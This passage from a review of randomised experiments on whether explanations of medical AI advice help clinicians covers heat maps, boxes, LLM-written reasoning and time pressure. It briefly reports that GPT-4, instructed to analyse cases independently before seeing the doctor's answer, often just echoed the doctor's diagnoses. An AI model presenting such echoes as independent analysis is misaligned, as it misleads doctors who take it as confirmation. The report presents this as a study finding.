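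This is a problem for the usual argument for heat maps, which assumes that a clinician who distrusts a prediction will decide as well as she would have without it. Here the software identified the errors almost perfectly, far better than anyone could from a heat map, yet clinicians still missed more treatments than they did with no AI. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the 7-point shortfall in overall accuracy was not.

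Experience with decision-support tools may help. In an exploratory analysis, clinicians who had used such tools before lost 9 points when shown wrong predictions and regained all 9 when the software withheld them. Clinicians without that experience lost 12 points and regained 3. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so Jabbour and colleagues do not attribute the difference to experience alone.

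### Boxes compared with typical examples

A box drawn on an X-ray is cruder than a heat map but shows much more clearly where to look. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues tested such boxes in *Care to Explain?* (2024), with 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Each doctor examined eight chest X-rays, then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI system called ChestAId. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two.

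In half the experiment, doctors saw what the researchers call local explanations, which were boxes marking part of the patient's X-ray. The other doctors saw global explanations, which describe how the system works in general. Their display showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's and stated that the system had found the two similar. Radiologists made both kinds of explanation by hand.

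| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time on the advice when it was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time on the advice when it was wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes improved accuracy when the advice was right and saved almost four seconds a case. In one case where the advice correctly named a broken rib, 64 per cent of doctors shown a box got the diagnosis, compared with 46 per cent of those shown a typical example from another patient. A broken rib is easy to overlook but fairly easy to confirm once someone points it out, and seeing another patient's broken rib doesn't help a doctor find it.

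The second row is worrying because roughly three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong when the advice was wrong, whichever explanation came with it. The 2.5-point difference between the two explanations could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the raw counts gives an interval from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better, so it is unclear from this experiment whether boxes increase overreliance.

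The researchers suspect that they do. They calculated how quickly doctors agreed with the advice, which they call "simple trust", and found that boxes sped up agreement whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice is right, fast agreement may just reflect a fast check, since a doctor who sees the fracture in the box can move on. That doesn't explain faster agreement with wrong advice. In a statement from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), senior researcher Paul Yi warned radiologists about relying on "whatever the computer tells us".

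The benefit also depended on whether the reader was a radiologist and on the confidence score shown beside the advice, which the researchers set at random between 65 and 94 per cent. When the advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the score was high, and radiologists only if it was low. This fits the idea that confident advice sways non-specialists, but the subgroups were small and the finding needs repeating.

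All the advice in this experiment came with an explanation. The experiment can therefore show that boxes worked better than typical examples, by about 5 points overall with this mix of right and wrong advice, but not that either works better than no explanation.

### Arrows for doctors who are not radiologists

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, did include advice without any marks. Their participants were 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who often have to read X-rays at night when no radiologist is available. Each doctor saw four X-rays with arrows pointing to the area behind the diagnosis and four without. The researchers dropped two of the eight cases from the analysis, one because the X-ray was normal, so there was nothing to mark, and the other because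 of a technical fault.

Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.120). Only the first gain was statistically significant, and only barely. The paper's title emphasises the non-radiologists, but the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance. Radiologists were also right so often that they had little room to improve.

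The larger limitation is that all the advice was correct. The researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice, so anything that made doctors more likely to agree would have raised their measured accuracy, even a brighter colour or a more impressive logo. Some doctors probably used the arrows to find what they had missed, but others may just have found the advice more convincing, and we cannot tell from this experiment which doctors did which. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that they tested an ideal scenario, and they expect that their participants would also have followed wrong advice, as many did in an earlier study with the same materials.

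In both experiments, marks on the image helped when the advice was right, but Prinster and colleagues appear to have used the same eight cases, so the two results are less independent than they seem.

### How often a heat map gives an error away

The biased models in the Michigan experiment were unusual because their mistakes had an odd and visible cause. Ordinary mistakes may have no such visible cause. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this without human readers. They trained two image models on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. About half to two-thirds of the diseases the models reported were false alarms, which gave the study many errors to examine.

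For each result they calculated how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest:

concentration = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies)

If the chest fills 60 per cent of the image and contains 96 per cent of the heat, the concentration is 96/60, or 1.6. A map with heat spread evenly over the image would score 1. If heat maps revealed errors, false alarms should have lower concentrations than correct findings.

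With the first model, a convolutional network, typical concentration values were between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct findings and false alarms. If one correct finding and one false alarm were picked at random, the correct finding would have the more concentrated heat map 48 per cent of the time at the original hospital, slightly worse than chance, and 62 per cent of the time in Hanoi. The model's confidence would be higher for the correct finding 65 and 69 per cent of the time, respectively. Adding the heat map to a confidence-based error detector never improved it by more than about one percentage point. In Hanoi it made the detector worse, because the rule learned at the original hospital linked concentration to correctness in the wrong direction.

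The mathematics of these maps gives reason to expect little from them. In this common type of network, the average value over the full map (before the software removes the negative parts) equals the model's raw score for the disease minus a fixed number, so the map is the score spread over the image. A confident false alarm must therefore produce strong heat somewhere, and because the model learned from chests, the heat will usually be on the chest. The map is not independent evidence of disease, although the location of the heat could in principle have carried extra information.

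The measure detects heat outside the chest area but not heat in the wrong part of the lung, an error a radiologist might notice. It would probably have rated many of the Michigan maps as acceptable, since ribs and spine lie largely within the chest area. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues had 85 doctors and medical students judge 80 chest X-rays each, with AI advice that was right 70 per cent of the time. Every participant worked through four conditions in random order: advice alone, advice with a heat map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. Three radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained.

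Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. Heat maps tended to help when their quality matched that of the advice, whether a good map appeared beside right advice or a bad map beside wrong advice. When the two did not match, as when a sensible-looking map accompanied a wrong diagnosis, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation. Heat maps also raised the average time per X-ray from 36.0 to 39.6 seconds.

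These results suggest two obstacles. Most errors leave a heat map that looks normal, which falsely reassures people. When a map does look wrong, as in the Michigan study, many clinicians still make the wrong diagnosis.

### Whether heat maps are a fair test

There is a lot of evidence that heat maps are bad explanations, and a defender of explanations could argue that their failure is therefore weak evidence about better ones. In the comparison by Chapagai and colleagues, the hottest point of the map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined in at most 57.5 per cent of findings, compared with 88.8 per cent when radiologists were asked to mark a single point. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), a radiologist scored explanations of 60 chest X-rays from 0 to 3 for clinical relevance, and most got 0. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware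 Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists who assessed a model for a muscle disease complained of "very broad and generic" highlights, and five did not trust the model at all.

Other formats sometimes do better than heat maps. Gambetti and colleagues describe a study in which 12 radiology residents understood a model's decisions better from counterfactual explanations than from heat maps. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. Participants rated heat maps harder to understand than no explanation (2.73 against 3.24 out of 5) and made the most false diagnoses when shown them. However, each participant saw only one right and one wrong diagnosis per format, so a single difficult X-ray could have produced that result. With the favourite format, a box with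 a written report, 32 per cent of participants' diagnoses were still false.

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* called heat maps essential, mainly for locating what the system had found. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with heat maps, and they read about 25 per cent faster. But they always read the scans without heat maps first, so these gains were on scans they had already seen. This report groups a 2026 dermatology experiment that included heat maps with the experiments on written explanations.

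The objection is weaker against the Michigan experiment than against the others. Those heat maps correctly showed that the model was relying on bones, and a sharper map would only have shown the same bones in more detail. A sentence such as "this score depends on the collar bones and spine" might have helped, and the researchers suggest that text could work better than images.

Prinster's boxes are also hard to dismiss as poor explanations, since radiologists drew them, yet doctors still followed most of the wrong advice. A box around a harmless shadow makes a wrong diagnosis look better supported, and drawing the box better would make that worse. Kayser and colleagues found something similar with text. Participants liked the written explanations best and heat maps least, but when the advice was wrong, they were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heat maps.

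A narrower version of the objection still holds, because none of these experiments tested an explanation that reliably contains a visible mistake, like the maze path that runs through a wall, when the advice is wrong. The outlined skin features in the melanoma studies come closest, but even an explanation that clinicians can check reveals only some errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of radiologists using AI to judge how far a cancer has spread, one kind of explanation let them check individual tumours but not the reasoning used to assign a stage from them.

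## Randomised experiments with written explanations from language models

A written explanation can give reasons that a heat map can't, such as a rash having a pale centre and a red outer ring. Language models can write such reasons for any case, and two randomised experiments published in journals in 2026 tested whether these explanations help doctors diagnose. The results seem to conflict. Primary care physicians judging skin photographs gained less from written explanations than from any other display, whereas radiologists gained most from a language model's step-by-step reasoning.

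### Skin photographs and primary care physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs each, without any patient history. The physicians typed as many as three possible diagnoses per photograph, starting with the most likely. An image model suggested one diagnosis for each, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the model would be right about 79 per cent of the time.

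The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of four displays. The plainest had only the suggested diagnosis and a confidence score. The others had a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of the language model GPT-4 that can process images.

An image model made the diagnosis. GPT-4V received that diagnosis and the photograph, with an instruction to list the reasons for the diagnosis. When the image model was wrong, GPT-4V therefore wrote reasons for a wrong answer. These reasons were arguments for the diagnosis and did not describe how the image model had reached it.

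Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct for 11.5 per cent of photographs, and one of their three diagnoses was correct for 16.1 per cent. The table shows the improvement in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Display | First diagnosis correct | Any of three correct |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence score | +25.8 (16.8 to 34.9) | +45.0 (35.2 to 54.8) |
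| Heat map | +21.6 (12.7 to 30.5) | +48.8 (39.2 to 58.4) |
| Similar images | +21.0 (11.2 to 30.7) | +43.8 (33.3 to 54.3) |
| Written explanation | +17.7 (9.0 to 26.4) | +36.9 (27.5 to 46.3) |

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology news story by Zewe, reports that clinicians performed best with only the model's prediction. That is true of the first column, but the 8.1-point gap between the plain display and the written explanation was not statistically significant, with an interval from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better. In the second column, physicians with heat maps did best. The plain display also included a confidence score, so nobody in the experiment saw a diagnosis alone.

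The journal version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 under a more sober title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The main results seem unchanged. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites the same figures of 17.7 and 25.8 points from the published article and notes that the difference is not significant.

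### Resistance to wrong advice, or too little use of right advice?

Wrong advice barely changed physicians' accuracy in any of the four groups, and Xu and colleagues conclude from this that physicians resist the AI's errors. But physicians who get only 11.5 per cent of diagnoses right can't become much less accurate. A physician who would have misdiagnosed a photograph anyway can copy wrong advice word for word without lowering her accuracy.

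The physicians greatly underused the system's correct advice, and written explanations did not eliminate the problem. Anyone who always put the system's diagnosis first would have been right about 79 per cent of the time. With advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only about 33 per cent of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right about 60 per cent of the time. Many of them apparently put the system's answer second or third, below a wrong answer of their own.

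Written explanations did have one apparent benefit. Physicians' confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. When the advice was wrong, confidence also matched accuracy better with written explanations than with the other displays. DHInsights takes this to mean that physicians had a better sense of when to be confident.

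The statistics don't quite support that reading. The reported p-value for the correlation of 0.49 is 0.010, which is what a sample of about 26 would give, so each physician seems to contribute a single data point that pairs their average confidence with their average accuracy. If so, the correlation means that the better diagnosticians tended to be more confident. It doesn't show whether a given physician could tell her right answers from her wrong ones. With 26 physicians, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is also wide, from about 0.13 to 0.74.

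### Medical students and lay people

The same researchers gave the skin task to 320 medical students. Participants counted as deferential if they were correct only on photographs that the AI also got right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, with an interval from 0.4 to 13.0.

The measure does not separate deference from lack of skill. Suppose a physician ignores the advice completely and has an 11.5 per cent chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly. If the advice is wrong for two photographs, she has about a 78 per cent chance (0.885²) of missing both and being counted as deferential. Students who know less dermatology would count as deferential more often, even if they were no more willing to follow a computer.

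Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, goes further and says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The supplementary tables show a less consistent pattern. Compared with participants who had one to three years' experience, the share who were deferential was 16 percentage points lower among those with 10 to 20 years but only 3 points lower among those with more than 20, and the last estimate is very imprecise. The tables for physicians also include an "under 18" age group, so at least one entry is presumably a mistake.

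The evidence from lay people is stronger. In a separate experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were melanoma. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI's advice was right for ten. Without AI, they got about 70 per cent right, so their accuracy had plenty of room to fall.

| Change in lay people's accuracy, in points | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 |
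| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the advice was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, as the persuasion account predicts and as Khanna and colleagues found with medical students. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 11.3 points wider with written explanations than with the plain display (p = 0.032). Dermatologists rated some explanations as inaccurate or uninformative. When the advice was right, lay people gained more from these weak explanations if they were written than if they were heat maps or similar images, so part of the effect came from the written format itself.

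In one of the researchers' examples, the image model called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma. GPT-4V then listed textbook signs of melanoma, including that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The mole was somewhat uneven, so a reader who checked would have found support for the wrong answer. Someone with training might know that harmless moles can also be uneven.

Compared with the plain display, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the advice was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. It therefore helps lay people on average only if the advice is right more than about 58 per cent of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). The system was right much more often than that, so the overall gain was larger with the written explanation (7.7 points) than with the plain display (4.8 points).

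### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published teaching cases, which consisted of a few sentences about the patient and one or two scans. The radiologists typed their diagnoses freely and had no time limit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

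- a short answer to the instruction "Diagnose the patient";
- a list of five possible diagnoses, likeliest first, with a reason for each;
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, often called a chain of thought.

The researchers describe the short answer as a diagnosis without an explanation, but it averaged 63 words and often included a brief reason, so the experiment compared a little explanation with a lot.

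| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| GPT-4's own diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% (first in list), 80% (anywhere) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed advice when diagnosis and explanation were right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
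| Followed advice when both were wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer, a difference that was only just significant (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). They were also 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. The list was slightly longer than the step-by-step text, so the benefit can't come simply from having more to read.

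### The advice changed along with the explanation

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and signs of cancer elsewhere in her body. The step-by-step output named the correct diagnosis, melanoma of the eye, but the list of five possible diagnoses put another kind of cancer first and omitted melanoma. A radiologist given the list in this case had worse advice as well as a different explanation.

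GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a short answer. The extra correct answer would add 5 points to the accuracy of a radiologist who followed it and would otherwise have got that case wrong. Radiologists followed correct advice about 91 per cent of the time, so the better advice alone could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tested for this in two ways, one of which was a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage over the short answer, multiplying the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 1.7 (p = 0.016). A radiologist who would be right 70 per cent of the time with the short answer would be right about 79 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning.

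The other test used only cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. In these cases, radiologists were correct 94.0 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8 per cent with the list and 89.6 per cent with the short answer. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect, and the list went from the worst format to the best. The researchers fairly object that this test drops the cases in which AI could make the most difference. But in those cases the explanation and the correctness of the advice changed together, so we can't tell which one mattered.

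The researchers also believe that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot errors, but it did so only in comparison with the list. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed step-by-step advice and short answers almost equally often (30.4 and 30.6 per cent). When the diagnosis was right but its explanation contained mistakes, they followed 81.2 per cent of the short answers and 94.0 per cent of the step-by-step advice. If they had been checking each step, the mistakes should have made them more doubtful, yet they followed this advice slightly more often than advice with sound reasoning. This is only a hint, because the cases were different, but it suggests that the reasoning persuaded radiologists more than it helped them to check the advice.

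The steps may be hard to check. In the output for the woman with the eye mass, one step was headed "Pathological Confirmation" but contained no laboratory result. It stated only that surgeons had removed the eye, and that they often do this for melanoma. A hurried reader could easily take the heading as evidence that a pathologist had confirmed the diagnosis.

Radiologists shown the list of five diagnoses usually followed the first one even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. This is plausible, but the list's errors were on different cases from the other formats' errors, and some of the list's cases may have been harder.

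The step-by-step output was 126 words longer than the short answer, which adds about half a minute of reading per case at 240 words a minute. A gain of 7.2 points is one more correct diagnosis in every 14 cases, so each additional correct diagnosis takes about 7 minutes of extra reading. If the explanation itself is responsible for only 2.7 points, each takes nearly 20 minutes. A radiologist with a difficult scan might accept either amount of extra reading.

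### How both results could be true

The two experiments conflict less than their main results suggest. The written explanation in the skin experiment may have lowered accuracy by as much as 20.7 points or raised it by as much as 4.4, compared with the plain display. Step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by between 0.3 and 14.2 points, compared with the short answer. Both ranges include a gain of 2 or 3 points, and the radiologists' gain falls to 2.7 points after the largest allowance for GPT-4's better answers.

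The true effects in the two experiments may also differ because the explanations were produced differently. In the skin experiment, a second model wrote explanations for a diagnosis it could not change, so they were much the same whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 produced its reasoning before or alongside its answer, and the reasoning apparently improved the answer. A hospital that buys such a system gets both the explanations and the better answers, so the 12.2-point gain over no AI may be the more useful figure for that hospital. That gain is not evidence that adding written explanations to an existing sepsis score would help.

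The doctors also had different means of checking the explanations. Radiologists could compare the steps with the patient's history and with scans of the kind they routinely interpret. Primary care physicians had one photograph, often of a disease they could not recognise. A doctor who doesn't know what fine scale around the edge of a patch should look like can't check whether the photograph shows it. This fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation is useful when it lets people verify the advice, but neither experiment tested the idea directly, and the radiologists' readiness to follow flawed reasoning counts against it.

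A cleaner test would be easy to design. Researchers could have the model reason step by step for every case, then show half the radiologists the full reasoning and the other half only the final diagnosis. Any difference between the two groups would then come from the explanation.

### Advice before or after the doctor's own diagnosis

Xu and colleagues also tested a form of cognitive forcing. Some participants diagnosed each photograph alone, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. Others saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered after it disappeared.

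Whether participants diagnosed before or after seeing the advice made no clear difference to their final accuracy. Physicians who diagnosed first were 2.0 points less accurate than those who saw the advice first, with an interval from 9.1 points worse to 5.0 better. Lay people who diagnosed first were half a point more accurate.

The abstract nevertheless warns that showing advice first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, and Columbia DBMI describes the order as a weak point in physicians' defences. The evidence is that the share of deferential participants rose when advice came first. Among physicians, the rise was largest with written explanations, at 19 percentage points. But the 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so that rise amounts to three or four people. The supplement reports no significant difference between the orders for physicians, and the measure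 has the flaw already described. The warning may be right, since anchoring on a first suggestion is a well-known bias, but this experiment gives it little support.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, studied the order in which doctors and AI gave their answers. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and next steps first. In the other, the doctors wrote their own answers and pasted them in before receiving the AI's analysis. The system was also meant to produce a table of where doctor and AI agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis, and the doctors could discuss the case with it.

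| Average score | All questions |
|---|---|
| Doctors' own answers, before AI | 75% |
| AI after the doctor | 82% |
| AI before the doctor | 85% |

These scores are marks on a 19-point scale, not shares of correct diagnoses. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The 3-point difference between the orders was not significant (p = 0.22), but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

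The 75 per cent comes from the first answers of the doctors who later received AI advice. No group worked without AI throughout, so the improvement to 82 per cent includes any gain from looking at the case again. Despite the overall improvement, the AI's advice lowered the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 8 per cent of cases, while raising it in about 36 per cent.

This trial appears to favour showing the AI's advice first, whereas Xu and colleagues appear to favour showing it last. The better order depends on who is more often right when the doctor and the AI disagree. Suppose showing the advice first makes doctors switch to the AI's answer in ten more cases out of every hundred. If the AI is right in seven of those ten and the doctor would have been right in two, doctors make five more correct decisions. If the AI is right in three and the doctor would have been right in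 six, they make three fewer. In this trial, GPT-4 alone scored close to 90 per cent and the doctors 75, so more switching probably helped. With a weak model, or for a kind of patient the model handles badly, showing the advice first would do harm.

The trial also revealed a problem with asking the doctor to go first. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but it often didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had received the doctor's answer. When the AI went first, its list contained all three of a comparable doctor's diagnoses 3 per cent of the time. A doctor who had missed a diagnosis could therefore read a better-written version of her own opinion and take it as confirmation.

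Software can easily keep the doctor's and the model's judgments independent. The model can complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer, and the display can hide the result until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

Doctors took an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI's input came first and 688 when it came second. The difference was not significant, and the average was more than ten minutes either way. The trial is therefore informative about a consultation over a puzzling patient, but much less so about an alert on a busy ward.

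### How much carries over from GPT-4

All three experiments used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have overtaken. The version Spitzer and colleagues used was already nearly two years old when they recruited their radiologists in late 2025. The size of the gains over working without AI is therefore out of date, because a system that is right in 19 cases out of 20 should help doctors more than one that is right in 15 or 16, if they follow it.

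Whether an explanation is worthwhile also depends on the model's accuracy. In the lay experiment, the written explanation added 2.9 points over the plain display when the advice was right 83 per cent of the time. If people reacted the same way to advice that was right 95 per cent of the time, it would add about 4.2 points. The ranking of formats could change too. Radiologists did badly with the list of five diagnoses mainly because the first was so often wrong, and the researchers suggest that lists may suit more accurate models.

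People's tendency to believe a fluent explanation is less likely to have changed, since it depends on the reader. A better model may even strengthen it, because its mistakes will probably come with more convincing reasons and doctors who rarely see mistakes will have less reason to check for them. The rate of overreliance could therefore rise while patients still benefit overall. For example, if a model is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and radiologists follow 30 per cent of its wrong advice, they repeat 6 errors in every 100 cases. If a better model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and they follow 80 per cent of its wrong advice, they repeat 4.

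In the skin experiment, GPT-4V's instructions did not allow it to contradict the image model's diagnosis. A stronger, newer model could instead diagnose the photograph without seeing that answer and alert the doctor if the two diagnoses conflict. The written explanation would then provide some evidence about whether the advice is right, which a defence of a fixed answer can't.

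## Experiments under time limits and in simulated emergencies

The radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning had no time limit, and the doctors who used GPT-4 on written cases spent more than ten minutes on each. Few researchers have tested clinicians under time pressure like that of a nurse who has one minute to deal with an alert. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe three recent experiments on AI advice under time pressure, none of which tested experts in the task. Their own experiment tested clinicians who treat serious injuries, and another team tested pathologists. In both experiments, advice always came with supporting information, so neither can show whether an explanation helps or harms a clinician in a hurry.

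Testing directly whether time pressure changes the effect of explanations would take four groups of clinicians, who see advice with or without an explanation and with or without a time limit. If explanations raised accuracy by 4 percentage points without a time limit but lowered it by 2 with a ten-second limit, a study that tested only one of these conditions would miss the reversal. A time limit can also change the effect of the advice itself, whether or not it comes with an explanation, and most of the evidence is about this effect.

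### How a time limit changes reliance on advice

A time limit could make clinicians rely more on AI advice, because checking the advice takes longer than accepting it. It could also make them rely on it less, because a clinician who has already made up her mind may have no time to reconsider. Experiments with the general public have found both effects. The effect seems to depend on whether people see the advice before or after they form their own view.

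In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course. The workers saw an AI prediction from the start and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction. Workers rejected these wrong predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. They rejected about 10 per cent of the other predictions at every time limit, so the extra time helped them catch errors without making them more sceptical in general. The size of the benefit is uncertain, as the 95 per cent interval for 15 more seconds runs from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

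Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer before they saw the AI's advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) note in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that, with this order, less time to reconsider usually lowered reliance on the AI. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that both results may be due to anchoring, in which people who are short of time stay close to whatever they saw or thought of first.

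Swaroop and colleagues also measured how a timer affected accuracy. In their main experiment, 316 members of the public chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying rules shown on the screen. Some saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. The AI suggested the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one the other 20 per cent. It always gave a short reason that people could easily check.

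| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Average score with advice from the start | 77% | 74% |
| Followed wrong or inferior advice shown from the start | 41% | 59% |
| Followed wrong or inferior advice shown after their own answer | 36% | 44% |
| Time per puzzle with advice from the start | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |

The timer clearly increased overreliance on advice that people saw from the start, but it also made the advice more valuable. People with advice scored 11 points higher than people without it when there was no timer, and 23 points higher when there was. Some of the overreliance may have been sensible, because an inferior medicine still earned half a mark and accepting it saved time. A rise in overreliance is therefore a poor reason on its own to take advice away from people in a hurry.

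An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no clear rise in overreliance under time pressure. Each person alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and people who had worked against the timer tended to keep hurrying after it disappeared. If clinicians do the same, a test that alternates timed and untimed work within one session will underestimate the effect of time pressure.

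The percentages from these experiments don't transfer to hospitals. The participants were not experts in the tasks, and their mistakes could not harm anyone. An experienced doctor may recognise a condition within seconds and so form a view before reading any advice. Hospital pressure also comes from other patients and interruptions rather than a clock beside each question. The tendency to stay with whatever came first seems more likely to carry over, and the two experiments with clinicians offer some evidence of it.

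### Pathologists with ten seconds

Before some genetic tests on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because too few can make the test miss a mutation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images. They worked alone first and then, two weeks later, assessed the same images with an AI system. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI system gave an estimate, marked the cells it had detected and showed typical examples. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

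| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The AI reduced the experts' average error by 1.8 points when they had time and by 3.1 points when they didn't. The gain was larger under time pressure, as in the alien puzzles, but here the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). The experts always did the round with AI second, so practice may have contributed to both gains.

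Reliance on the AI, measured with a variant of the weight of advice from the blood-product study, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to analyse the same 560 assessments, reports nearly the same rise, and average expert confidence of 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. The experts apparently relied more on the AI without feeling less confident.

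This measure of reliance is flawed because the "earlier estimate" was two weeks old. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40 per cent and, two weeks later, would say 50 with or without AI. If the AI suggests 60, the measure records a reliance of 0.5, although the advice changed nothing. Estimates made in ten seconds are probably less consistent than unhurried ones, so ordinary inconsistency may account for some of the rise.

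Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI led an expert across a threshold of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assessments (7 per cent), an expert followed the AI from the correct side to the wrong one. There were 19 such cases with the countdown and 19 without it. In 29 assessments, an expert followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it reduced the average error. The 7 per cent understates overreliance as usually defined, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right.

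The researchers conclude that time pressure made these mistakes more severe. In the 38 harmful cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Trauma decisions against a countdown

Mastrianni and colleagues studied decision support for the first minutes after a badly injured child reaches hospital, when a team has to decide whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They first surveyed 19 physicians at an American children's hospital about what a display should show. Seventeen wanted a recommended treatment, 15 wanted the probability that the child would receive the treatment, and 15 wanted the patient information that the model had used. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed.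 Most of the people Mingels interviewed in the Netherlands did want facts about the model as a whole, but physicians probably have no use for those facts while treating a badly injured child.

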